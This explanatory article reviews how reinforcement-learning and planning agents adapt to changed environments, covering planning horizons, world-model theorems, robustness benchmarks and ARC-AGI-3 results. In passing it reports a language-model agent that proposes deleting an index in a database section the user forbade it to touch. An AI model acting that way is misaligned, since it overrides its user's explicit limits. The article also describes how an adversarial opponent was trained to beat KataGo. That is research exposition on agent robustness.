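NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights, recovered faster than plain PPO from all three changes. RE3, which rewards agents for visiting a wide variety of states, recovered from the lava change in only a fifth of its runs. It had the fastest average recovery after that change, but the averages leave out runs that did not recover. DIAYN encourages the agent to learn several distinct behaviors, which helped most with the walking robot.

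ICM rewards an agent for reaching outcomes it predicted badly, but it focuses on changes that the agent's own actions cause. Balloch suggests that this could lead the agent to overlook other changes in the environment. NoisyNets, which uses random noise to explore, was among the methods that sometimes missed the shortcut when lava became safe.

Earlier training generally seems to have helped these agents learn. Plain PPO took 2.56 million steps to learn the original key task but only 1.50 million to adapt to the new key. On the walking robot task, PPO took 7.99 million steps at first and 3.40 million after the change. All ten exploration methods also adapted to these two changes faster than they had learned the original tasks, although the comparison leaves out runs that never recovered.

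Balloch writes that the methods that adapted best were slower to learn the first task, which would suggest a trade-off between learning quickly and adapting well. The detailed results don't consistently support this. With the walking robot, DIAYN and NoisyNets recovered fastest from the change and had also been the two fastest to learn to walk.

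## Does planning further ahead make an agent more fragile?

Most of the agents described so far choose an action directly from what they have observed. A planning agent first predicts what would happen after several possible sequences of actions, and then picks one. To do this, it needs a world model, which predicts how its environment responds to actions. (Some theorems imply that any sufficiently general agent contains such a model, even if nobody built one in.) Its planning horizon is how many steps ahead it looks. A longer horizon lets the agent accept a small loss now for a larger reward later. But it also makes each choice depend on more predictions, and more of those predictions will be wrong if the environment changes.

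### From predictions to actions

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a software platform for testing planning agents and describes their usual design. An encoder turns a camera image into a list of numbers called a latent state. A predictor estimates the next state from this state and a possible action. Feeding that estimate back into the predictor with a second action gives an estimate of the state after both actions, and so on up to the horizon. A search procedure uses these predictions to compare many action sequences. The agent carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again.

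The agent in *HaM-World* (2026), which controls simulated robots, starts with 128 random sequences of six actions. It scores them, draws 128 new ones that resemble the best 16, and continues for six rounds before it takes a single action. The score of a sequence is

$$\hat r_0+\gamma\hat r_1+\gamma^2\hat r_2+\dots+\gamma^{H-1}\hat r_{H-1}+\gamma^H\hat V(\hat z_H)$$

where H is the planning horizon, r̂ is the predicted reward at each step and V̂ is an estimate of all the reward that comes after the horizon, starting from the predicted state ẑ. An agent with a short horizon therefore doesn't ignore the distant future. It relies on V̂ instead, which it also learned in training and which can also be wrong in a new environment.

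### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the task for good. Its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 98% | 82% | 13% |

If a new environment raises the error rate from 1% to 2%, the agent loses about a tenth of its successes on the short task and nearly two-thirds on the long one. A drop in reliability that barely shows up in a short test can therefore cause many failures on a long task.

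This calculation depends on the length of the task, not on how far ahead the agent plans, so it applies equally to an agent that never plans. It also depends heavily on the assumption that errors are permanent. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and it completes about 90% of the 100-step tasks.

Real agents don't follow the formula closely. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or by joining several tasks. Success generally held steady or declined gently at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early on websites and later for operating systems and databases, while even small extensions reduced success on robot tasks.

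A constant error rate would produce a different curve, with the largest losses over the first few added steps. The agents therefore probably made errors more often as the tasks grew, although the added stages may also have been harder or contained more steps.

Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the failed runs into seven categories. About 72.5% of the failures were kinds that arise during a task, such as a bad sub-plan, a misread instruction or work built on an earlier mistake. The other 27.5% involved lost memory, forgotten constraints or false assumptions. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments section of a database. Much later, the agent proposes deleting an index there, even though the instruction is still in its context.

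On a sample of 40 failures, the language model's classifications closely matched one human annotator's (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two human annotators agreed less well (0.61), so the exact percentages depend somewhat on who sorts the failures. Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger base models are unlikely to solve the problem alone. Their curves cover only GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet, both more than a year old, so they provide limited evidence about what stronger models can do. They also didn't compare familiar environments with unfamiliar ones, so the results show where long tasks go wrong but not whether training made the agents worse at adapting.

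### How a wrong model distorts the value of a plan

Errors also accumulate inside the agent's predictions, before it has done anything. Let M be the true environment and M̂ the agent's model of it. Suppose the two agree about rewards, which lie between 0 and R_max, but the model's probability for any event at the next step can be off by up to ε. For any policy π, the model's estimate of its value is then off by at most

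$$\left|V^{\pi}_{M}-V^{\pi}_{\hat M}\right|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^{2}}$$

The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that carry much weight. It appears twice in the bound because the model can be wrong at each of those steps, and each error can distort the estimate of all the reward that follows.

For example, suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step until it falls into a pit, after which it earns nothing. At each step it has a 1% chance of falling in, but its model leaves the pit out. With γ at 0.9, the model predicts a value of 10, but the true value is 9.2. With γ at 0.99, the model predicts 100, but the true value is about 50. The effective horizon is ten times longer, and the error is about sixty times larger.

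An overestimate does no harm if it applies equally to every plan, since the agent will still choose the same one. The agent loses the most when the model underestimates the best plan and overestimates a bad one, and this loss can be as large as twice the bound.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why looking less far ahead can give better results in the long run. Suppose the real objective uses a discount factor γ_eval, but the agent plans with a smaller γ. It builds its model from n observations of each action in each state. With probability at least 1 − δ, it falls short of the best possible policy by no more than

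$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^{2}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{\gamma}|}{\delta}}$$

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is the loss from planning too short-sightedly, which disappears when γ equals γ_eval. The second is the loss from planning with an imperfect model. It grows with γ and shrinks as the agent collects data. The best horizon is usually intermediate and gets longer as the model improves.

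Π_γ is the set of policies that are optimal under some possible dynamics. If γ is 0, the agent takes the largest immediate reward whatever its model predicts, so the set contains only one policy, barring ties. If γ is close to 1, a large share of all policies could look best under some model, and the agent can then choose one that fits chance patterns in its data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that the set grows gradually with γ, which makes the planning horizon a convenient way to control this overfitting.

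Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and two actions. The agents built their models from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions and were scored with a discount factor of 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below about 0.65, an effective horizon of roughly three steps. These problems favour short horizons because each action leads at random to one of five states, so an early choice soon stops mattering. An agent that looked only three steps ahead might never find its way out of a maze with a single exit.

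The bound predicts the direction of the effect but is too loose for choosing a horizon. With 20 observations of each action in each state, a bound that holds with 90% probability stays close to or above 100, the largest loss possible in these problems. In practice, one can instead choose the horizon by building a model from part of the data and checking its plans against a model built from the rest. When Jiang and colleagues did this, the agents did nearly as well as with the best fixed horizon for each amount of data.

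The same pattern appears in larger problems. In *HaM-World*, where the model is a neural network, the best horizons were between 6 and 14 steps. Extending the horizon to 20 lowered performance on three of four tasks, by 8.8% to 85.8%. According to the paper, long forecasts can fail when each prediction draws different states slightly closer together. After many predictions, the states are almost identical, and the planner can no longer tell good plans from bad ones.

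All this suggests that an agent should plan less far ahead when it enters an unfamiliar environment, where its model is poor, and further ahead as it learns. A planning horizon tuned to the training environment may be too long elsewhere. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) found in *POMRL* that relevant experience reduces this problem for agents that meet a series of related environments and can estimate what those environments have in common. In a small test problem, giving more weight to accurate prior knowledge of this kind improved the agent's plans and lengthened its best horizon.

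The horizon can also vary within one environment. The method in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) learns how quickly the model's errors build up around each state and sets the horizon accordingly. It learned considerably more efficiently than the methods it was compared with. But the agent learns these error estimates from experience, so they may be unreliable in states it has never visited.

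### Search can find the model's mistakes

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, which is often one the model overrates. Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that are all equally good, and the model's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will seem about 2.5 better than it is. With 1,000 plans, it will seem about 3.2 better.

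This doesn't necessarily make searching harmful. If some plans are better than others and the model's errors are about the same size for all of them, a wider search will still tend to find better plans, though the results will be worse than the agent predicted. A wider search can do harm when the model is badly wrong about some plans. Suppose 1% of the possible plans end in a crash, but the model ranks them above all the others. An agent that compares 10 random plans has about a 10% chance of finding one of these and choosing it. With 100 plans the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is almost certain.

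When an agent plans further ahead, its search covers more plans whose outcomes its model could predict incorrectly. With four possible actions at each step, there are 1,024 sequences of five steps and about a million sequences of ten. A change in the environment adds to the danger by increasing the share of plans whose outcomes the model predicts incorrectly.

Maes and colleagues may have seen this effect in Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. Four planning agents learned from the same recordings of an expert. Three succeeded in 78% to 94% of attempts, but the fourth, TD-MPC2, succeeded in only 12%. Maes and colleagues conjecture that its planner chose actions unlike those in the recordings, and that its predictor got the results of those actions wrong. TD-MPC2 normally collects its own data as it trains, so it can try such actions and learn their actual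 effects.

The best-known case of a strong planner losing to something unfamiliar comes from Go. By the early 2020s, programs that had learned by playing against themselves and searched many moves ahead were much stronger than any human. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, one of the best of these programs. Ordinary amateurs could beat this opponent, but it won most of its games against KataGo by steering KataGo into positions that rarely arise in self-play. People then learned one of its methods, surrounding a ring-shaped group of stones, and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

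KataGo planned with the exact rules of the game, so its weakness lay in its estimates of who was ahead, which it had learned from games against itself. Giving it much more time to search corrected some of these mistakes and made the attack less successful, but didn't make the program safe. Training it against known attacks protected it well from those attacks, but newly trained opponents still found ways to win. Self-play is a narrow training environment in one respect, because the agent only meets opponents that play like itself.

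### Planners in changed environments

Maes and colleagues also tested three planning agents in Push-T after changing the colour, size or shape of something in the scene. The table gives their success rates.

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the agent | 12.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Colour of the block | 22.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Colour of the background | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
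| Size of the agent | 22.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Size of the block | 20.0% | 18.0% | 16.0% |
| Shape of the agent | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |
| Shape of the block | 12.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |

The success rates of LeWorldModel and PLDM fell by more than half after almost every change, including changes of colour that had no effect on how the block moved. DINO-WM was less sensitive to most of the changes, perhaps because its encoder had already been trained on a much wider range of images, but it also started with a lower success rate. The size of a model's prediction errors was a poor guide to whether its plans would work, since successful and failed attempts had similar ranges of error.

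These results show that the agents were fragile, but not that planning caused this. Maes and colleagues also trained an agent to copy the expert's actions without planning, and it succeeded in 75% of ordinary Push-T attempts. They didn't report how it performed in the changed scenes, so we can't tell whether its success rate would have fallen less than the planning agents' did.

Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without world models in *VIGOR*. They trained agents on clean images of simulated robots, then tested them with seven kinds of visual change, such as new backgrounds, lighting and camera positions. TD-MPC2, which uses a world model, had the lowest average score of the eight existing methods they tested, with 599 on a set of control tasks and 40 on a set of manipulation tasks. The best of the eight had no world model and scored 752 and 92.

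The best method was designed specifically to cope with visual changes, so its lead may not be evidence against planning. DrQ-v2, a more standard agent without a world model, scored 626 and 41, only slightly better than TD-MPC2. Park and colleagues then adapted TD-MPC2 to visual changes too. They heavily altered half of the training images and trained the world model to predict the same future from an altered image as from a nearly unaltered one. The same planner now scored 778 and 132, higher than all eight methods. When they left out the training that made the predictions consistent, the score on a smaller set of tasks fell to 89% of the full method's on control and 46% on manipulation. Much of the planner's fragility therefore came from how its model had been trained. The agent in *HaM-World*, another planner, also coped comparatively well. It had the highest return of the agents tested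 under all 12 changes its developers tried, including altered dynamics and delayed actions.

A model that predicts the next step more accurately doesn't always produce better plans. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced LeWorldModel in a simple world of two rooms joined by a door. Singh compared three trained models by their one-step prediction error, relative to a baseline that assumes nothing moves. The agents had 50 steps to reach a position that a recorded agent had occupied 25 steps (a near goal) or 100 steps (a far goal) after the start.

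| Model | One-step error | Near goals reached | Far goals reached | Average final distance from far goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier model | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 40.5 |
| Original developers' model | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 122.5 |
| Singh's corrected model | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 116.6 |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 111.1 |

The more accurate models did better on near goals, but the least accurate model did best on far goals by a wide margin. On far goals, the other two finished farther from the goal on average than an agent acting at random, although they reached more goals than it did. They usually failed by overshooting. Tripling the time limit raised the least accurate model's success rate to 80% but barely helped the other two. Singh suggests that an accurate model may lead the planner to commit to extreme actions, but did not test this.

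Three models are limited evidence. Each came from a single training run, and the two that overshot used three frames of history while the other used one. Another of Singh's results, a 39-point difference between two types of goal, was highly significant with one model and disappeared with another. In every test, the planner searched only 25 steps ahead, in five blocks of five actions, so the far goals tested what happens when a goal lies beyond the planning horizon. A longer horizon might have helped.

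### Looking again, and avoiding the unfamiliar

The standard remedy for accumulating errors is to replan often. Suppose a robot's model misjudges every step by one centimetre in the same direction. If the robot follows a 20-step plan without checking its position, it ends up 20 centimetres from where it expected to be. If it checks and replans every five steps, it is never more than five centimetres from its latest prediction. When errors can be undone, replanning can also let the agent recover from them, which removes the harshest assumption behind the 37% figure, that recovery is impossible.

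Replanning doesn't make distant predictions more reliable, though, as Jing and Boularias (2025) point out in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*. The agent still uses those predictions to choose its next action. In *HaM-World*, the agent replanned after every action, and a horizon of 20 steps still hurt its performance on most tasks. Singh's planner, by contrast, carried out all 25 actions before planning again. It therefore planned only twice in 50 steps, which may have contributed to the overshooting.

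An agent can also replan and repeat the same mistake. As with the closed route earlier, if it doesn't remember that a door was locked, every new plan may lead back to that door.

Jing and Boularias propose steering the planner away from situations the model doesn't know. They trained a second network, on the same images as the world model, to compress latent states and then reconstruct them. It reconstructs familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its error serves as a measure of novelty. The planner then looks for the plan with the lowest cost

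$$L=L_g+w\sum_i L_r(z_i)$$

where L_g is the difference between the predicted final state and the goal, L_r(z_i) is the reconstruction error for each predicted state along the way, and w sets how strongly the agent avoids novelty.

They tested this with a simulated robot that pushed small particles or a rope, or moved a cloth, and they deliberately kept the training sets small. They measured the average distance between the final arrangement and the goal. The table shows how much each novelty weight w changed that distance compared with the ordinary planner (w = 0). A minus sign means an improvement.

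| Novelty weight w | Particles | Rope | Cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | +8% | −27% | −20% |
| 0.25 | −7% | −18% | −42% |
| 0.375 | −6% | −16% | −11% |
| 0.5 | −1% | −7% | −34% |

Weights of 0.25 and above improved the results on all three tasks. The smallest weight worked best for the rope but made the particle task slightly worse. Each figure comes from only five scenes, and the cloth results vary erratically as the weight increases, so the experiment can't establish which weight is best. Jing and Boularias suggest that too large a weight leaves the goal with too little influence.

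The robot only faced gaps in its training data, and the method may work less well in a new environment. If nearly everything is unfamiliar, the penalty applies to every plan and does little to separate good plans from bad ones. It may also keep the agent near the few things it recognises, when it needs to try something unfamiliar to learn how the new environment works. Avoiding novelty makes most sense where a mistake could do lasting damage. Otherwise, it could protect the agent from a few bad plans but prevent it from ever correcting the model that produced them.

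## Can the ability to plan also help an agent adapt?

A planning agent depends on its model, but correcting one mistake in that model can improve many decisions at once. Suppose a robot carries supplies between two hospital wings of 25 rooms each. It normally crosses a bridge, but there is a longer route through the basement. If the bridge closes, all 1,250 possible trips between the wings, counting both directions, need a new route. A robot that stores a separate habit for each trip has to relearn every one, while a robot with a map can mark the bridge as closed and plan a new route to the same destination.

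A neural network without a map might have less to relearn than this, because what it learns on one trip also affects similar trips. The robot with a map has to notice the closure and have the basement on its map. If a new shortcut opened instead, the robot might never notice it, as some of Balloch's agents missed the newly safe lava.

### Coping with many changes requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied what an agent must know to cope with changes like these. A causal model lists the direct causes of each variable and gives the probability of each of its values given those causes. The probability of a whole situation is then a product,

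$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_i P(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

where pa_i stands for the values of the direct causes of v_i. A change to one variable's mechanism alters one factor and leaves the others as they were, much as closing the bridge leaves the rest of the map intact. Given an accurate causal model, one can therefore work out the best policy after any change of this kind. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the loss grows in proportion to the error.

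Their main theorem is the converse. If an agent makes the best decision after every change in a large enough set, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its reward. If its decisions are only nearly optimal, they are enough to reconstruct an approximate model, which may leave out weak causal links.

An example shows how the proof works. A robot must cross a garden path without seeing whether it is wet. It earns 1 for walking slowly on a wet path or fast on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. We want to find p, the probability that the path is wet when someone turns the sprinklers on. We tell the robot that someone will turn them on with probability q and otherwise dry the path. Walking slowly then earns qp on average and walking fast earns 1 − qp, so an optimal robot switches from fast to slow when q reaches 1/(2p). If it switches at q = 0.625, p must be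 0.8.

Repeating the test with the sprinklers off might give a probability of 0.1. Since the two probabilities differ, the sprinklers must affect the path. The full proof works backwards in this way from the causes of the reward to their own causes. If the robot can lose up to 0.05 of its expected reward by choosing badly, it might switch anywhere between 0.594 and 0.656, and we could only tell that p is between about 0.76 and 0.84.

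The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, including random mixtures of changes. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, and the theorem excludes a few finely balanced tasks. It also covers only decisions that don't influence the reward by changing the environment. This rules out navigation, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks. They also assume that the agent knows which change has occurred. An agent that had to discover the change would have a harder task, so it would need at least the same knowledge.

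Training data may not contain this knowledge. If a robot only ever observes sprinklers and wet paths together, it can't tell from its data whether sprinklers wet the path or wet paths trigger the sprinklers. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, however much having one would increase its reward.

### Reliability on long tasks requires a predictive model

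A second theorem concerns new goals in an unchanged environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent whose goals are either a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the charger, then clean the kitchen", or a choice between two such sequences. A goal's depth n is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. A failure rate of δ means the agent achieves every goal up to depth n at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

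The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state, always acts the same way in the same circumstances, and has at least two actions to choose from. The probabilities of moving between states never change. Under these assumptions, one can estimate each of those probabilities from the agent's choices alone. If the true probability is P and the estimate is P̂, then

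$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof turns the agent's choices into bets. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes. Before pushing it ten times, the agent presses a red button to bet that the door will open at most k times, or a blue one to bet that it will open more than k times. The red bet wins 35% of the time when k is 6 and 62% when k is 7. An optimal agent switches from blue to red at 7, which gives an estimate of (7 − 0.5)/10, or 0.65, for the door's chance of opening. With 100 pushes it would switch at 70, for an estimate of 0.695. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could sometimes choose the worse bet, so its first red choice in the ten-push game could come anywhere from 6 to 8.

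The estimate can therefore be more precise when the depth is greater or the failure rate is lower. The table shows the largest possible error for a true probability of 0.5.

| Goal depth | Failure rate 0 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

An error limit of 0.71 is uninformative, since guessing 0.5 for any probability can't be wrong by more than 0.5. But even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must encode an accurate model if that rate holds for deep enough goals. For low failure rates and deep goals, Richens and colleagues also derive an approximate error that shrinks faster, as the sum of terms proportional to δ/√n and 1/n.

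Rare events are an exception. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the error bound at a depth of 101 is about 0.014 even for a perfect agent, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can be reliable in training without having learned much about events that seldom happen there, and some of those events may be common in other environments.

Agents that only pursue immediate goals don't need a model of this kind. If one lever is more likely than another to open a door, an agent can choose the right lever without knowing either probability. Richens and colleagues prove that even when an agent is perfect at such one-step goals, its choices can't be used to put bounds on the probabilities. Long tasks give an agent more opportunities to fail, but learning to do them reliably also requires knowledge the agent could use for other goals.

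The researchers tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. At a depth of 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked on average. However, these agents already planned with an explicit model, so the experiment shows that one can recover a model from behaviour, but not that an agent trained without a model will develop one.

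Together, the two theorems imply that coping with new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Suppose pressing a button in a building always lights a lamp and unlocks a door at the same moment. To plan there, an agent needs to know only that both will happen. If someone removes the lamp, the agent also needs to know whether the lamp's circuit controlled the lock.

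### Accurate where it counts

No realistic agent is reliable at every goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an agent's policy isn't optimal and depends only on the current state and goal, then for any failure rate below 1, the agent will fail more often than that on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can multiply over the long sequence of sub-goals that a deep goal requires.

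They therefore examine one transition at a time, such as the chance that turning a key opens a particular door. They use goals whose best possible success rate depends on that probability alone. The agent chooses between bets that the transition will happen exactly r times or exactly r + 1 times in n attempts, and its choices give an estimate of the probability. If they are also consistent with the true probability, the method certifies the transition. For failure rates below 0.5, the estimate then satisfies

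$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}P(1-P)$$

With n at 100, a failure rate of 0.01 and a true probability of 0.5, the largest possible error is about 0.008, compared with about 0.07 under the earlier general bound. The new bound isn't always tighter, because greater depth shrinks only its first term. With a failure rate of 0.1, the earlier bound is tighter from a depth of about 530. The 2025 proof requires the agent to be reliable only on a particular set of n goals, so dropping the requirement of competence everywhere is a smaller change than it sounds.

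In a maze with 625 positions, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that failed certification. The agent took nearly optimal routes to the key and the door, but often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper. This agent also planned with an explicit model, so the experiment shows that certification can find the reliable parts of an existing model.

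*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise describes a useful model as one that captures the properties relevant to its purpose, not every detail of reality. But a change in the environment can make other details relevant. A hospital robot that has always crossed the bridge could have a complete model of the bridge and no model of the basement. Certification would not reveal in advance how the robot would cope in a new building, because the method needs the true probabilities as a reference. Poor performance wouldn't show whether the robot had a wrong model or was using a good one badly. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent fails at a set of goals, one can construct an incorrect model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as successful.

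These theorems assume an agent is already competent and show what it must know. They don't show that training in a narrow environment produces that competence or knowledge. The two theorems about goals also assume that the environment's probabilities stay fixed, so a model recovered from the agent's choices after the bridge closes may describe the building as it was before the closure. An agent's choices can also encode a model that the agent never uses to plan.

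### Looking ahead and recovering from errors

Experiments on language-model agents show more directly what planning can add. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026; not the team that tested agents on lengthened tasks) had agents answer questions by moving through a network of linked facts, with at least one correct path always available. The simplest agent took whichever step looked best at the time. A second used beam search, which keeps several partial paths but still ranks them by how good each step looked. A third simulated two steps ahead before choosing.

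The researchers' own method, FLARE, simulates longer paths and has a language model compare the full paths. It uses the results to revise its estimate of how good each possible first step is, takes one step, and plans again. The table shows how often each agent chose a first step that looked good but led somewhere bad, when, on average, it made its first error, and how often it recovered.

| Measure | Step by step | Beam search | Two-step lookahead | FLARE |
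|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Planning made recovery more than five times as likely, though FLARE still failed to recover about 70% of the time. All the methods failed when the researchers forced every agent to begin with a trap, and they did about equally well when the first step was forced to be correct. Much of planning's benefit therefore came from avoiding early mistakes. A planner also can't distinguish two paths whose rewards differ only beyond its horizon.

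In ALFWorld, the simulated household, an agent that reasoned before each action succeeded in 61.3% of tasks. Adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%, about the same as the 77.4% of an agent trained with reinforcement learning. Planning during use can sometimes replace further training, which would be valuable in an environment where an agent has had no chance to train. But planning takes computing power. FLARE used about 21,000 tokens on the fact networks, and without a component that limits which actions it considers, it needed 61,000 to reach similar accuracy.

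In the main tests, Wang and colleagues gave the planners the true consequences of every action, so the agents did not have to correct a model. The results show that an agent can recover from its own mistake when it knows how the world works. If a link in the network had disappeared and the planner had not known, its simulations would have contained the same error as its original plan.

### Learning to write out what will happen

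In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning to predict consequences helps a model generalise. They trained small language models from scratch to craft target items by combining materials in three invented settings, such as alchemy. One model learned to give only its next action, while the other learned to first write out how each combination would change what it had. The tests used new combinations of familiar items.

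Writing out the changes raised average success on tasks of one to five steps from 89.5% to 98.9%. Success rose by 39.3 percentage points on tasks of six to eight steps and by 45.8 points on longer ones. The model that skipped this writing used fewer tokens and learned faster at first, but it levelled off at a lower success rate. The more efficient agent clearly generalised less well, but the reason is uncertain because the written version also spelled out the recipes and the search for a plan. This gave the model more to learn from and more computation before each action, either of which could explain part of the benefit.

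Models that knew every recipe they needed usually failed to combine them into longer plans than any they had practised. Models trained only on short tasks succeeded in 90% of them, but in 0.4% of medium-length tasks and none of the long ones. Models trained on all the short and medium tasks succeeded in 88% of medium tasks but under 2% of long ones. Adding half of the available long examples raised success on long tasks to 75%. These results fit Liu and colleagues' tentative finding that training environments requiring more planning did less harm to performance in other environments.

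Men and colleagues also found that new knowledge can be hard to add to a model of this kind. When they trained a student model to imitate a teacher that had learned different procedures, the student's existing predictions could get worse before it had fully learned the new procedures. The hospital robot could mark one bridge as closed without changing the rest of its map, but a network that stores its map in its weights may not be able to change one part without affecting the rest. An explicit model avoids this problem because an agent can rewrite one rule and leave the others alone. Some recent agents, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have built explicit symbolic models for themselves.

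## How well do the strongest agents of 2026 cope with unfamiliar environments?

GPT-6 Astra built its symbolic models while playing ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that counts how many moves a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game. The best official score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 100% in December. Some of the rise came from stronger models and some from letting a model keep its earlier reasoning.

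### Games without instructions

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, which later levels combine. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar pictures, so players have to rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

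Let h be the number of actions people typically needed to finish a level, and a the number the agent took. An agent that finishes the level scores

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}$$

with a cap on the credit for beating people. Taking twice as many actions as people earns 25%. Taking five times as many, the most that official tests allow, earns 4%, and an unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game is worth a fifteenth of the total. An agent that finished the first level of every such game at human speed and then got stuck would score 6.7%.

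*ARC-AGI-3* describes its games as 100% solvable by people, but a game could qualify even if only two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. The baseline h leaves out anyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, and the official scores for commercial models come from 55 of the private games. ARC Prize made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics, so scores on the two sets aren't comparable.

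### From under 1% to 100%

The table shows official scores. In the standard setup, a model keeps only its visible notes and a limited record of the game. In the other setup, the model also keeps the private reasoning it wrote before earlier moves.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
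| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. ARC Prize is developing a successor, ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether a system can come up with new ideas.

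### How the earlier models got stuck

In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses 160 replays and reasoning records to explain these low scores. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written solution to each game, and a person checked the findings.

Most often, a model noticed what an action did but couldn't work out how to use it. In one game, Opus 4.7 had seen by its fourth step that one key rotated a container and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it could reproduce the target picture by rotating the container to the right angle and then dipping it.

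The models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Sokoban and CoinRun. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout. After making a mistake like this, a model wasted moves testing rules that the game didn't have. Prior knowledge got in the way because the models couldn't tell that none of the games they knew applied. Narrow training wasn't the cause, since they had learned about many games.

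In another game, Opus 4.7 learned a false rule from a lucky win. It finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough that the mistake didn't matter. As with goal misgeneralisation, early success didn't distinguish the right rule from a wrong one. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but by then Opus 4.7 had decided that clicking on each target would fill it, and it never recovered.

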